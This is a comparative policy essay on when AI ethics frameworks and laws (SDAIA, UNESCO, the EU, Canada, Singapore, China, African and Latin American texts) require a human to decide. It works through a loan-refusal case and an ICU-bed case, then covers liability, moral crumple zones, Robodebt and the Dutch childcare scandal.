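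Maryam Al Misnad, the Qatari minister who launched the charter, warned that refugees, displaced people and others may have limited ability to challenge decisions. A family that software wrongly drops from a food distribution list may have no phone or address and may not know that software was involved, which is a good reason to require review in advance. The charter sets minimum standards, but its legal force is unclear, so "mandatory" may mean only that the organisations adopting it have promised to comply.

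### Do Gulf states want a human involved in every system?

In their comparison of Gulf and European policy, Albous and colleagues conclude that the Gulf texts call for human involvement in all AI, while the EU's AI Act requires it only for high-risk systems. This seems to reverse the usual view of the two regions.

The researchers analysed the national AI strategies of the six GCC states and related policies published between 2018 and 2024. They drew on two theories from policy studies, one about how problems, policies and politics combine to put an issue on a government's agenda, and the other about how governments share decisions with companies and civil society. Neither theory is designed to measure how strict an oversight duty is.

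Their own coding complicates the finding, because they found human oversight in only three of the six strategies. The choice of documents matters too. For Qatar they coded the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Qatar* (2019), which sets out six pillars for moving the country towards wide use of AI and predates the ministry's ethical guidelines. ICESCO set national strategies aside when preparing the Riyadh Charter because they are primarily plans for industrial and economic development. A strategy that mentions human involvement without a risk threshold may simply not have addressed the question.

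The ethics texts are a better test.

| Text | Systems covered | Human involvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SDAIA Principles, 2023 | All AI, though only recommended where there is little or no risk | Authorised users must be able to intervene |
| UAE guidelines, 2022 | Systems that make or inform significant decisions | Designated people can override; no delegation of life-and-death decisions |
| UAE Charter, 2024 | AI in general | An emphasis on human judgment, with no specific act |
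| Qatar's humanitarian charter, 2026 | AI in humanitarian work | A human must review high-risk decisions |

Only the UAE Charter fully fits the description "all AI", and it requires nobody to do anything. The SDAIA Principles come close, with a more substantial duty. The UAE guidelines and Qatar's charter both use a threshold, as the EU does. (Qatar's charter came out after the study, so the researchers could not have considered it.)

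The finding therefore roughly holds for general statements but not for specific duties. The texts also differ much more in legal force than in scope. Breaches of the AI Act's oversight duties will carry fines once those duties apply, while all four Gulf texts are soft law or have no clear legal force.

### Africa: a continental strategy and a withdrawn draft

The African Union's Executive Council endorsed the Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in July 2024. The strategy calls for AI that is people-centred, inclusive and directed towards African development. It is not binding and leaves member states to write the rules.

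The best-known African argument for community values comes from *ubuntu*, a southern African philosophy often summed up as the idea that a person is a person through other people. Sabelo Mhlambi, a computer scientist, applied it to AI in a 2020 paper for Harvard's Carr Center. He argued that Western thinking defines a person by rationality, which makes it easier to hand decisions about people to machines, while ubuntu defines a person by relationships. On this view, an automated refusal can be wrong even when it is accurate, because it excludes someone from the community without anyone having dealt with them. That would justify keeping a human in the loop even where software makes fewer mistakes than people do. Most of the official texts instead justify oversight by the risk of error and bias.

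The African Union has a binding instrument, its 2014 convention on cyber security and personal data, which took effect in June 2023 for the states that have ratified it. Under the convention, a person should not be subject to a decision with legal or significant effects based solely on automated processing that evaluates them. The European rule before the GDPR was very similar. The convention also requires data protection rules to respect individuals' rights while recognising the prerogatives of the state and the rights of local communities, but it gives the protection against automated decisions only to individuals.

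South Africa's government went further in April 2026, when it published for comment a draft national AI policy that made human control a basic requirement. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft within weeks, after journalists found that it cited academic work that does not exist. Malatsi thought the most plausible explanation was that officials had included AI-generated citations without checking them. He said the lapse proved that human oversight of AI is critical.

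The withdrawn draft imposes no duties. It had presumably passed through several officials before publication, any of whom could have checked a reference. A requirement of human control would have fully applied to this case, but would not by itself have prevented it.

South Africans still have a right under the Protection of Personal Information Act, which was passed in 2013 and mentions neither AI nor ubuntu. Section 71 restricts decisions with legal or substantial effects that are based solely on automated profiling, including profiling of creditworthiness. A company may make such a decision in connection with a contract if it protects the person's interests, for instance by letting them make representations and explaining the logic well enough for them to do so. The phone customer from Vienna would therefore have had a reasonable case in South Africa.

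### Latin America: Brazil's bill and Colombia's framework

Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated processing, but it does not require a human to carry out the review. In 2019, President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed a clause that would have required this, and Congress let the veto stand. A bank can therefore use the same software to make a decision and to review it.

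Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would restore the requirement for human review in the case of high-risk systems. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Under the Senate's text, people affected by a high-risk system could obtain an explanation, contest the decision and have a human review it, taking account of the context, the risk and the state of the technology. Developers and deployers would also have to arrange human supervision. Fines could reach 50 million reais per violation.

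The Senate bill is close to a combination of the AI Act's duties and the GDPR's rights, but it would also let people defend their rights in court individually or collectively, which reflects Brazilian legal tradition. Brazil has long allowed prosecutors and associations to sue on behalf of groups. Collective claims would suit harms that no single user would bother to contest. They would also protect a community without requiring anyone to define its values, because the group would only need to show that the system had violated its members' rights.

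Colombia has adopted an Ethical Framework for AI, a soft-law text that the government published in 2021. Its principles include responsibility, human control of the decisions that AI systems make, and priority for the rights of children and adolescents. Few other national frameworks have a principle like the last one. It comes from Article 44 of Colombia's constitution, under which children's rights prevail over the rights of others. An official overseeing software that allocates school places would therefore know whose interests come first in a conflict, whereas a general reference to "national values" would not settle that question.

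### What the appeals to values change

Salim AlMalik, ICESCO's director-general, says the organisation wrote the Riyadh Charter because existing international charters did not take the values of the Islamic world into account (ICESCO, 2025). *What Islam can contribute to the global AI ethics debate*, an opinion article in Arab News, argues more broadly that the digital world rests largely on Western norms and that societies with other values need not adopt them. On this view, values make a large difference because they determine what counts as harm. For example, a chatbot that mocks a prophet would fail the Fiqh Academy's conditions even if it met its maker's standards.

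The firm Al Ansari, by contrast, finds that Qatar's principles "closely mirror emerging international standards". ICESCO's paper also lists the OECD's and UNESCO's recommendations and the EU expert group's guidelines among the frameworks that the Riyadh Charter would draw on. Without any references to Islam, the charter's governance principles would still include human control, accountability, redress and compensation.

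The UAE's 2022 guidelines have the most detailed procedure for community values. They suggest that organisations identify and document the norms of the community where they will use a system, check throughout the system's life whether it conforms to them, and update the documented norms as society changes. An auditor could ask to see these documents. The wording closely follows *Ethically Aligned Design*, a guide from the IEEE, an engineers' association based in the United States. The procedure has the advantage that it can accommodate any community's values, but its weakness is that it doesn't specify any.

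The sceptics are mostly right about human oversight and accountability. None of the appeals to Islamic, African or national values in these texts changes when a human must decide or gives an injured person a new claim. Mhlambi's argument would change when a human must decide, but no government has adopted it as a rule. The values mainly affect what an overseer should look for and, in Colombia, whose interests should prevail. This makes almost no difference to a customer refused a phone contract, but it could matter a great deal to a company whose chatbot answers schoolchildren's questions about religion, and to a child whose question the community would prefer to leave unanswered.

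## When a human must decide: the same two cases under each framework

Regional values have little effect on when a person must decide, and shared vocabulary is a poor guide to it too. A bank whose software refuses loans, or a hospital whose software ranks patients for its last intensive-care bed, would have very different duties under frameworks that all use the words "accountability" and "human oversight". Researchers have repeatedly counted the principles that AI ethics documents share, and accountability ranks near the top each time, with human oversight somewhat lower, which gives an impression of broad agreement.

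### What the counting studies measured

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 guidelines. He searched Google and several academic databases for documents no more than five years old, then kept those that covered AI ethics as a whole and had mattered in international discussion. He counted a guideline as covering an issue if it discussed the issue in at least one paragraph, and he counted passing mentions only in very short texts. Seventeen guidelines covered accountability, and twelve covered "human oversight, control, auditing", which he treated as a single issue.

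Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 84 documents and grouped their content under eleven principles. Responsibility, which includes accountability and liability, appears in 60 documents (71%). Oversight has no group of its own. The closest group is freedom and autonomy, which covers consent, choice and self-determination and appears in 34 documents. Some documents recommend oversight as a means to transparency, and others as a way to prevent harm. Because they placed the right to challenge a decision under justice and fairness, a government that added an appeal procedure to its principles would have raised the count for that group but not for responsibility.

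*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020), a study from Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, coded 36 prominent documents for 47 principles, grouped into eight themes. Accountability appeared in 97% of the documents and "human control of technology" in 69%. The human control theme covered human review of automated decisions, the ability to opt out of such decisions, and general statements that people should stay in control.

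*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) had the largest sample, 200 guidelines. It identified at least 17 recurring principles and released its data as an open database. According to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*, most of the guidelines valued accountability, but most also proposed no practical methods for carrying out their principles. Very few valued children's rights, which Colombia's framework puts first.

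A count shows only that a document covers a subject. In Hagendorff's table, the EU expert group's guidelines, the OECD's principles and the Beijing AI Principles, which the Chinese science ministry backs, all get the same mark for oversight, control and auditing. But the EU experts accepted a human in command as one form of oversight, while the OECD's 2019 wording leaned towards having a human make the decision. The OECD loosened that wording in 2024, which would not have changed its mark. Egypt and UNESCO would also score the same in a count of the phrase "final human determination", although the power to stop a system seems to be enough under the Egyptian charter.

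Length doesn't affect a count either. Microsoft's principles are 75 words long and the 2019 first edition of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* is 108,092, but each gets one mark for accountability.

Most of Hagendorff's 21 guidelines are also among the 84 that Jobin and colleagues analysed, so the two studies aren't independent evidence of a consensus. American and British bodies issued more than a third of the 84, and no African or South American country has a document of its own in the set. Hagendorff left out Dubai's text and most others that concern a single country, which is the kind SDAIA later issued.

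Tidjon and Khomh (2022) made an even cruder count in *Never trust, always verify*. They selected 100 principles from reports published between 2017 and 2022 and searched them in a spreadsheet for strings such as "Responsib" and "Fair". This search can't distinguish "the provider is responsible for harm" from "the ministry responsible for transport", and it would also match "Fair" to "foreign affairs" unless somebody checked the results. However, the keyword list usefully separates human oversight, contestability and controllability.

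Counting can also understate agreement, because the studies looked mainly at ethics guidelines rather than laws. The GDPR and China's data protection law both protect people, in different ways, from significant decisions made only by software. South Korea's 2020 ethics standards don't list human oversight as a requirement, but Korean law now requires it for high-impact AI.

Jobin and colleagues found that the documents rarely define responsibility and accountability, and that there is substantive disagreement about what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to implement them. Hagendorff noticed that the most popular issues were those for which engineers had developed, or could develop, technical solutions. That would help explain why oversight appears less often than accountability, since a company can install software that keeps records but has to hire and train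 people to oversee a system.

### Two cases

In the first case, a private bank's software refuses a customer a personal loan. The software uses ordinary financial data, no employee sees the application, and the customer receives the refusal by email a few seconds later.

In the second case, a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and three patients who need it. At three in the morning, software ranks the patients by their chance of recovery. Does a person have to decide before the top-ranked patient gets the bed?

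The table gives the position in December 2026. "Not stated" marks a point that the framework leaves open.

| Framework and case | Does it apply? | What brings a person in | When | Who | What that person may do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDAIA Principles, loan | Yes, as soft law | A general duty to allow intervention | Not stated | "Authorised users" chosen by the bank | Intervene in the decision |
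| SDAIA Principles, bed | Yes, as soft law | A decision about preserving life, or harm beyond remedy | Not stated | Not stated | Oversee, with no guaranteed final say |
| UNESCO, loan | Yes, voluntary | The applicant's objection | After the refusal | A designated staff member | Review and correct the refusal |
| UNESCO, bed | Yes, voluntary | Life and death, irreversibility | Before anyone gets the bed | A human, not otherwise specified | Make the final decision |
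| EU, loan | GDPR now, AI Act from December 2027 | A ban on solely automated decisions, or the applicant's request where an exception to the ban applies | Before the refusal, or after it under an exception | Someone competent, with authority to change the result | Decide, or reconsider the refusal |
| EU, bed | GDPR if nobody really decides, AI Act from December 2027 at the earliest | The same ban, and later the high-risk category | Before anyone gets the bed (GDPR), or during use (AI Act) | Competent, trained staff | Decide (GDPR), or disregard, override or stop the system (AI Act) |
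| Canada, loan | Not to a private bank | In a federal programme, impact Level III or IV | Before the decision | A federal official | Make the final decision |
| Canada, bed | Not to an ordinary hospital | In a federal hospital, probably Level IV | Before the decision | A federal official | Make the final decision |
| Singapore, loan | Yes, voluntary | The bank's estimate of harm, or a request if the bank offers reviews | Usually after the refusal | Whomever the bank appoints | Review the refusal |
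| Singapore, bed | Yes, voluntary | The hospital's estimate of harm | Before anyone gets the bed, if the hospital chooses a human in the loop | Presumably a doctor | Make the final decision |
| China, loan | Yes, as law | The applicant's refusal of a solely automated decision | After the applicant objects | Not stated | Decide in place of the software |
| China, bed | Yes, as law | The type of project, or a patient's refusal of a solely automated decision | Before launch, or after a patient objects | An ethics committee, with outside experts for listed projects | Approve, change or reject the project |

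Even where the hospital's row has gaps, someone would almost always be in charge, because medical law and professional rules generally make doctors responsible for treatment, whatever an AI framework provides. The gaps matter more at the bank, because no profession is responsible for loan decisions in the same way.

### Answers that don't follow the stakes

The hospital bed matters far more than the loan, but EU law currently gives the borrower more definite protection than the patient. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits the automated loan refusal in principle, and even where the bank relies on her explicit consent, she can insist that a person reconsider. Article 22 doesn't apply at the hospital if a doctor weighs the ranking and then makes a real decision. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems haven't taken effect yet.

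If nobody at the hospital decides, the GDPR is much stricter for the hospital than for the bank. The ranking uses health data, and an organisation may base a solely automated decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. An unconscious patient can't consent, so the hospital has to involve a person unless such a law exists. This requirement comes from the use of health data, not from the risk to life.

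The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers emergency patient triage, which probably includes this system. Once the Act's duties begin, the hospital will need competent people who can disregard or override the ranking, but nobody will have to approve a ranking before it takes effect. The Act requires advance approval only for remote biometric matches, which two people must confirm, with exceptions for policing and border control. EU lawmakers require more human checks before a guard acts on a face match than before a patient loses a bed. They could reply that a hospital has doctors on duty, while the guard may see nothing except the match.

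Canada's Directive has the strictest binding rule for a case like the bed, but it applies to neither system because it binds federal departments. Banks are private companies, and most Canadian hospitals come under the provinces. If a federal department ran both systems, it would probably need to have a human decide who gets the bed, at Level IV, and get the Treasury Board's approval for the software. The loan is less certain, but a refusal that the applicant can get reversed within weeks looks like Level II, at which the software may decide alone.

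A Chinese borrower has an unusually strong right to refuse a major decision made only by software, because she keeps that right even if she signs a consent form. A bank might dispute that one small loan is a major decision, however. The same right does little for the patients, because by the time a man learns that the software ranked him third, someone else already has the bed.

In China, the patient's protection had to come much earlier, from the ethics committee that reviewed the project and, if the system counts as highly autonomous, from outside experts. These reviewers can reject a bad ranking method, which would protect every future patient, but they never see the three people waiting at night. The hospital might also avoid the expert review by having a doctor confirm each ranking, since the system would then be less autonomous. That would be good if the doctor really makes the decision.

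In Singapore the hospital fills in the matrix itself. Severity is high and a doctor has at least a few minutes to decide, so a human in the loop is the obvious choice, although the PDPC assigned no level of human involvement to that part of its matrix. The bank's case is less clear-cut. It could rate the harm from a refusal as low because the customer can apply elsewhere. But if the other banks buy scores from the same credit agency, they will probably refuse her too, and she would be left without a loan even though each bank had rated the harm as low.

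UNESCO's text is clear about the bed, but whether it requires a human decision on the loan depends on what the money is for, and the software may not have that information. If the customer wanted a car, she can complain, get the refusal corrected and buy the car a month late. If she needed the money to complete the purchase of a house, the seller may have found another buyer by then. The refusal is then "difficult to reverse", which calls for a human decision beforehand.

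SDAIA's clause on life and irreparable harm applies to the bed case, but a hospital could easily overlook it. The Arabic text, *مبادئ أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, lists the clause among the controls for developers building and testing a system. The same principle's controls for the period after launch cover regular monitoring of reliability but don't mention human oversight. A hospital that bought finished software and read only the controls for running it would have to rely on the general duty of oversight in Principle 7.

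Under the Saudi text, an overseer can also check a system against SDAIA's fairness principle, which forbids organisations to limit a system's function to particular groups on grounds such as sex, race, religion or age. Age is an obvious input to a ranking by chance of recovery. A doctor in Riyadh who noticed that the software always put the oldest patient last would have grounds to question it, though the hospital could answer that age affects survival.

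SDAIA also requires that people affected by a system know when AI has processed a result. The Saudi borrower would therefore know to ask for an explanation, but she has no right to have a person make the decision.

### The Saudi score applied to both cases

To these duties, SDAIA's 2026 risk framework adds a score equal to likelihood times impact. The likelihood is annual, so the score depends on how often a hospital uses the software.

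Suppose that one ranking in every 1,000 is wrong in a way that costs a patient's life. A small hospital faces the choice over a last bed five times a year, and a large one 400 times. The yearly chance of at least one such death is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5% at the small hospital

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 33% at the large hospital

The small hospital's risk is "rare" and scores 1 × 4 = 4, which is medium. The large hospital's is "likely" and scores 3 × 4 = 12, which is high. But a patient in either hospital faces the same danger each time the software runs. The annual figure helps a manager who wants to know how often something will go wrong, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a doctor should look at this ranking.

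The bank can score higher than the small hospital. If its software refuses 10,000 loan applications a year and 2% of those refusals are wrong, it wrongly refuses about 200 people. Harm is then near-certain, so its likelihood is rated 4. With a medium impact of 2, the score is 8, which is high. An organisation that ran both systems and assigned its reviewers to the one with the highest score would have people check loan decisions and let software decide who gets the last bed.

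These grades also depend on what an assessor counts as "catastrophic". An assessor who did not count a single death would give the hospital's risk an impact of 3. The small hospital would then score 3 and the large one 9, so neither would change colour band.

The likelihood grade is less reliable than the severity grade. If one ranking in 1,000 is wrong, the small hospital would see an error once every 200 years on average, so its staff can't learn the rate from experience and have to rely on the supplier's tests. Gowling WLG reports that SDAIA lists the gap between testing and real use among the main challenges of AI risk. SDAIA also defines AI risk as a combination of likelihood, severity and uncertainty about how the model will behave, but the score is only likelihood multiplied by severity. A well-studied model and a new one can therefore get the same score, even if the likelihood estimate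 for the new one is largely a guess.

The 2023 clause on life and irreparable harm applies whatever the probability, so a medium score doesn't remove the duty of oversight. A high score alone doesn't bring a person into the loop either. A careful hospital would apply the 2023 clause first and use the score for other decisions, such as which safeguards to pay for. SDAIA doesn't specify that order, and a risk manager is likely to work mainly from the newer, more detailed document.

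### Four triggers and what they leave out

The answers for the bank and the hospital differ because the frameworks use different triggers for human involvement. The four main triggers are the legal category of the system or decision, the expected harm, irreversibility, and a request from the affected person. Most frameworks combine at least two.

#### Legal category

The EU's high-risk list and China's list of projects for expert review both work by category. Lawmakers set the categories in advance, so a bank knows its duties before it buys the software, and a regulator can check those duties without estimating probabilities. Saudi Arabia's draft Responsible AI Policy would move the kingdom in this direction because, according to Digital Policy Alert's account of the consultation, SDAIA would classify systems itself.

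A list covers only the uses its drafters thought of or could agree on. Software that helps a landlord choose between tenants doesn't appear to be on the EU's list unless it also assesses creditworthiness, although being refused a flat can do more damage than being refused a loan. A category can also be too broad. EU lawmakers put a model that decides on €50 overdrafts in the same tier as one that decides on mortgages, because both assess creditworthiness.

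Article 22 of the GDPR also uses a category, decisions "based solely on automated processing", but this one depends on human involvement being missing or only nominal. Once one doctor is genuinely making the decision, the article therefore doesn't determine how many of a hospital's doctors should look at a ranking or how long they should spend on it.

#### Expected harm

Singapore and, since 2026, Saudi Arabia let organisations judge how likely and how serious a harm is. The best argument for this method is that reviewers have limited time and should spend it where they can prevent the most harm. That principle is sound, but it doesn't support the result the Saudi score indicates, because the score leaves out how much time a review takes.

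Suppose each of the bank's 200 wrong refusals costs the customer 5,000 riyals, for a total of 1 million riyals a year. At the small hospital, the expected number of deaths is 5 × 0.001 = 0.005 a year. If a death counted as a loss of 10 million riyals, a crude assumption, the expected loss would be 50,000 riyals a year. The bank's software would then do twenty times as much expected harm.

However, checking all 10,000 of the bank's refusals for six minutes each takes 1,000 hours, while checking the hospital's five rankings for half an hour each takes two and a half. If the reviewers caught every error, an hour of checking would prevent 1,000 riyals of expected harm at the bank and 20,000 at the hospital. Reducing expected harm would therefore mean having a doctor check the hospital's rankings first. UNESCO reaches the same answer without this calculation.

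The two methods still give different answers in other cases. If the hospital made thousands of irreversible decisions a day, each with a tiny risk, reviewing every one might prevent very little harm for each hour spent. A manager who followed expected harm would let the software decide, while one who followed UNESCO's text would still need a person to make each final decision. The same problem arises constantly with self-driving vehicles.

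The bank also makes the estimate itself, and it saves money if it rates wrong refusals as minor.

#### Irreversibility

UNESCO, the 2023 Saudi text and the top two levels of Canada's Directive all use irreversibility as a test for when a human must decide, as does Singapore's newer advice on AI agents. This test doesn't require an estimate of the software's error rate, and it is usually easier to see that a decision can't be undone than to know whether that rate is 0.1% or 1%.

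The rule does little about mistakes that are common but reversible. The bank's 200 wrong refusals may all be reversible, so none would need a human decision beforehand, even if many of the customers never complain. A refusal also counts as reversible if the bank could reverse it, even if it never does.

The last bed also poses a problem for rules that require human approval before an irreversible act, which work well when it is safe to wait. Singapore's default for AI agents is to refuse any action that nobody is available to approve. This is sensible for a payment, which can go out in the morning. But if the only doctor is in surgery for the next forty minutes, leaving the bed empty is no safer for the three patients, because that decision is also irreversible.

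A hospital could keep a second doctor on call, or let the ranking take effect after a set time and have the doctor review it as soon as possible. Keeping a second doctor on call satisfies UNESCO's phrase but costs more. Letting the ranking take effect leaves the final decision to the software on the hospital's busiest nights. UNESCO's "as a rule" might permit this, and under the Saudi clause a hospital could perhaps argue that oversight was available. None of the six frameworks contains a procedure for this situation.

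#### A request from the affected person

Under the GDPR's exceptions and China's Article 24, the affected person triggers the human decision. UNESCO's designated staff member and the PDPC's recommended reviews work in much the same way. This is the only one of the four triggers that neither lawmakers nor the organisation running the system controls.

A customer's request for human review can also be justified on grounds other than preventing harm. She may think the institution owes her an answer from a person even if the software is right 98% of the time and her loss is small. Someone who cares only about expected harm would consider most such reviews a waste of staff time, since most of the refusals were correct. Better statistics wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what the institution owes her.

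Patients can't make a request while they are sedated, and their families may not know that software ranked anyone.

Requests also work best when only the organisation loses by changing its decision. A bank can approve one more loan without taking money from another borrower, but the hospital has one bed, so moving the third patient to the top means moving someone else down. If the man's family does find out in time and demands that a doctor reconsider, the doctor will hear from them. None of the frameworks gives a hearing to the patient whom the software put first, who would lose the bed if the objection succeeded and may be unconscious too.

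## Who answers for a wrong decision, and who can enforce it

Suppose the hospital's software ranks a patient third by mistake, and he dies after another patient gets the bed. Rules about when a doctor must look at the ranking don't settle who answers for his death. The people who built and used the software may deserve blame (moral responsibility). The hospital's managers may require an explanation from an employee and discipline them (internal accountability). A court or regulator may order somebody to pay (legal liability).

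Each can exist without the others. A developer who knew about a flaw and kept quiet may deserve blame but owe nothing legally. Under some liability rules, a manufacturer must pay even if nobody was careless.

### Whom each text makes answerable

| Text | Who must answer | Internal accountability | Legal liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDAIA Principles | Designers, developers, those responsible for systems, assessors (morally) | Appointed officers, annual ethics report | None |
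| OECD principles | Every AI actor, according to its role | Records, risk management, audits where justified | None |
| EU AI Act | Developer and deployer, each for its own duties | Quality management, logs, appointed overseers | Fines once the duties apply, but no compensation |
| GDPR | The organisation that decides why and how to use the data | It must be able to show that it complies | Fines and compensation |
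| Canada's Directive | Normally an assistant deputy minister | Consequences from the Treasury Board | None of its own |
| UK transparency records | A "senior responsible owner" for each tool | Questions from superiors and Parliament | None of their own |

The Saudi list includes designers, so they can't avoid responsibility by saying they only wrote the code. But SDAIA doesn't divide responsibility among the four groups, so each can assume that another has the larger share. A patient or borrower harmed by a wrong decision would do better to look outside the Principles. CMS notes that the Saudi central bank and the Food and Drug Authority enforce their own requirements in finance and health care, and that these increasingly apply to AI.

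The OECD principles make everyone involved accountable "based on their roles", which is fair but makes it easy for each company to describe its role as minor. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands in 1996. For example, a data supplier, a developer and a bank may each have made a small mistake that would have been harmless without the other two.

EU lawmakers gave developers and deployers separate duties. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes on the developer's duties.

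Canada and the UK make a particular official answerable for a public system. This may encourage more care than any list of principles, because the official knows before launch that their own career is at risk. But the accountability is still internal. Someone wrongly refused by a Canadian department can't use the Directive to claim damages from the assistant deputy minister, who may also have changed jobs by then.

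### Can a machine be responsible?

Another way to deal with the problem of many hands is to hold the machine itself responsible. Baker McKenzie's English summary of the Saudi principles does this with the phrase "the technology itself", but the Arabic text doesn't. The idea was taken most seriously in Europe, where the European Parliament (2017), in a resolution on robots, asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

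This was one of six options that Parliament asked the Commission to study, and only for the long term. Parliament also stated that "at least at the present stage the responsibility must lie with a human". For now, it wanted liability to depend on the instructions a robot had received and its degree of autonomy, so that the longer someone had trained the robot, the greater the trainer's share of the liability would be.

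Giving a robot electronic personality could help a victim, who would have only one party to claim from. If a delivery robot burnt down a warehouse, the warehouse's owner wouldn't have to prove whether the programmer, the seller or the user was at fault. But a robot owns nothing, so somebody would have to put money in its name. If the robot's fund held €50,000 and the warehouse cost €400,000, the victim would lose €350,000 unless someone else was also liable.

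More than 150 experts objected to the proposal in a 2018 open letter to the Commission. According to Euronews (2018), they called it "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and said that science fiction had distorted Parliament's view of robots. MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018) reports that they also argued it would let manufacturers avoid liability. If the robot is liable but can't pay, as in the warehouse example, its manufacturer might avoid damages it would otherwise have owed.

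The letter's signatories also argued that if a robot's status followed the model of a human being, the robot might acquire human rights, which they thought would contradict the European Convention on Human Rights. The letter had 257 signatories by June 2018. RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), by a legal scholar who signed it, also questions Parliament's definition of autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without outside control, since even the Game of Life, a simple mathematical simulation, could be said to take decisions.

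The argument about rights is weaker, because companies are legal persons without having all the rights of human beings. The argument about money is hard to answer. Electronic personality is useful only because of the money set aside, and Parliament's other options included compulsory insurance, which already exists for cars, and a compensation fund. Neither requires a new kind of legal person.

A European Commission expert group also concluded in 2019 that AI systems did not need separate legal personality, and pointed out that granting it would mean assigning funds to the system, according to Inside Privacy's *Commission Expert Group Report on Liability for Emerging Digital Technologies*. *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a scholarly critique, objects to the group's "radical exclusion" of electronic personhood and to how little it did to put compulsory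 insurance and compensation funds in context. As recently as 2025, the jurists of the Islamic Fiqh Academy thought the question of legal personality worth studying.

UNESCO's members rejected legal personality for AI in 2021. Inter Press Service said UNESCO's phrase "natural or legal persons" means "humans", a common misreading. A legal person is usually a company, so UNESCO's text doesn't guarantee that any individual will answer for a wrong decision that kills a patient.

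### The overseer who takes the blame

If a machine can't be held accountable for a wrong decision, blame may fall on the nearest person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person with limited control over an automated system who takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

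Her account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, explains how this happens. Ice blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot handed control back to pilots who had little practice in flying by hand, and four minutes and twenty seconds later the plane hit the sea. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if the pilot gets a specified time to take over. The manufacturer knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. American news coverage still focused on the pilots.

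The idea fits less well in a case that Elish discusses but that ended after her article was published. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but this was off whenever Uber's software was driving. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if necessary.

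Within days, the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. They charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

So far this is what Elish would predict. But Vasquez could probably have prevented the death. American crash investigators concluded in late 2019 that she had been looking at her phone and an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. They also blamed Uber for assessing its safety risks poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that sets in when a car nearly always drives itself. Uber had earlier cut the crew from two people to one.

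Vasquez was therefore partly to blame, but other people had made the decisions about the software, the brakes and the size of the crew, and only she was convicted. This suggests that investigators should find out who made the overseer likely to fail, as well as whether the overseer could have stopped the harm.

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The operators had no way of knowing that it had malfunctioned, and by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first, inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. She expects crumple zones to form mostly in the first days after a well-publicised accident. She relies on a handful of cases and mainly American press coverage, and doesn't examine legal liability.

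Rules on human oversight can prevent harm, but they can also create crumple zones, where individuals take the blame for a system's failure. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, a developer will be able to show that its ranking software had an override button, and the hospital will have a record of which doctor didn't press it. The Act limits this danger by placing the duties, and therefore the fines, on organisations. SDAIA's "authorised users" are more exposed to blame because they have no guarantee of support.

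### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the state itself was the deployer. From 2015 the government used tax records to look for people who had received too much in welfare payments. The tax records gave each person's annual income, but entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, so the software divided the annual figure evenly across fortnights.

Someone might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job, claimed benefits and correctly reported no income. The software would divide the annual total of A$26,000 by 26 fortnights, count the resulting A$1,000 as income in every fortnight on benefits, and calculate a debt. Staff had previously checked such discrepancies themselves, often with the employer, but now the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

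Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts by simple arithmetic, without AI. The government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

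Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way didn't fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left out their warning. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled against the method in individual cases. The department didn't appeal these rulings, which were not published, and it kept sending debt notices to other people until November 2019. A royal commission published its findings in 2023, and the next year the Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times. It could sanction only those who still worked in the public service.

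An accountability clause stating that designers and operators are morally responsible would not have stopped Robodebt, because officials went ahead despite a warning about the law. A rule like Canada's would have helped more, because a named official would have had to consult lawyers and publish an impact assessment before launch. But departments fill in those assessments themselves, and officials who left the legal problem out of a Cabinet paper might have left it out of the assessment too.

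A narrower clause, requiring a department that loses such a case to appeal or stop using the method for everyone, would probably have worked better. It would have ended Robodebt, or brought it before a higher court, in 2017. None of the frameworks compared here contains this rule, and their contestability provisions only let a person correct an individual decision.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

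In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay childcare allowances, often tens of thousands of euros. It applied the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs could lose a whole year's allowance. Officials first estimated that there were about 26,000 victims. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000, each entitled to at least €30,000. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

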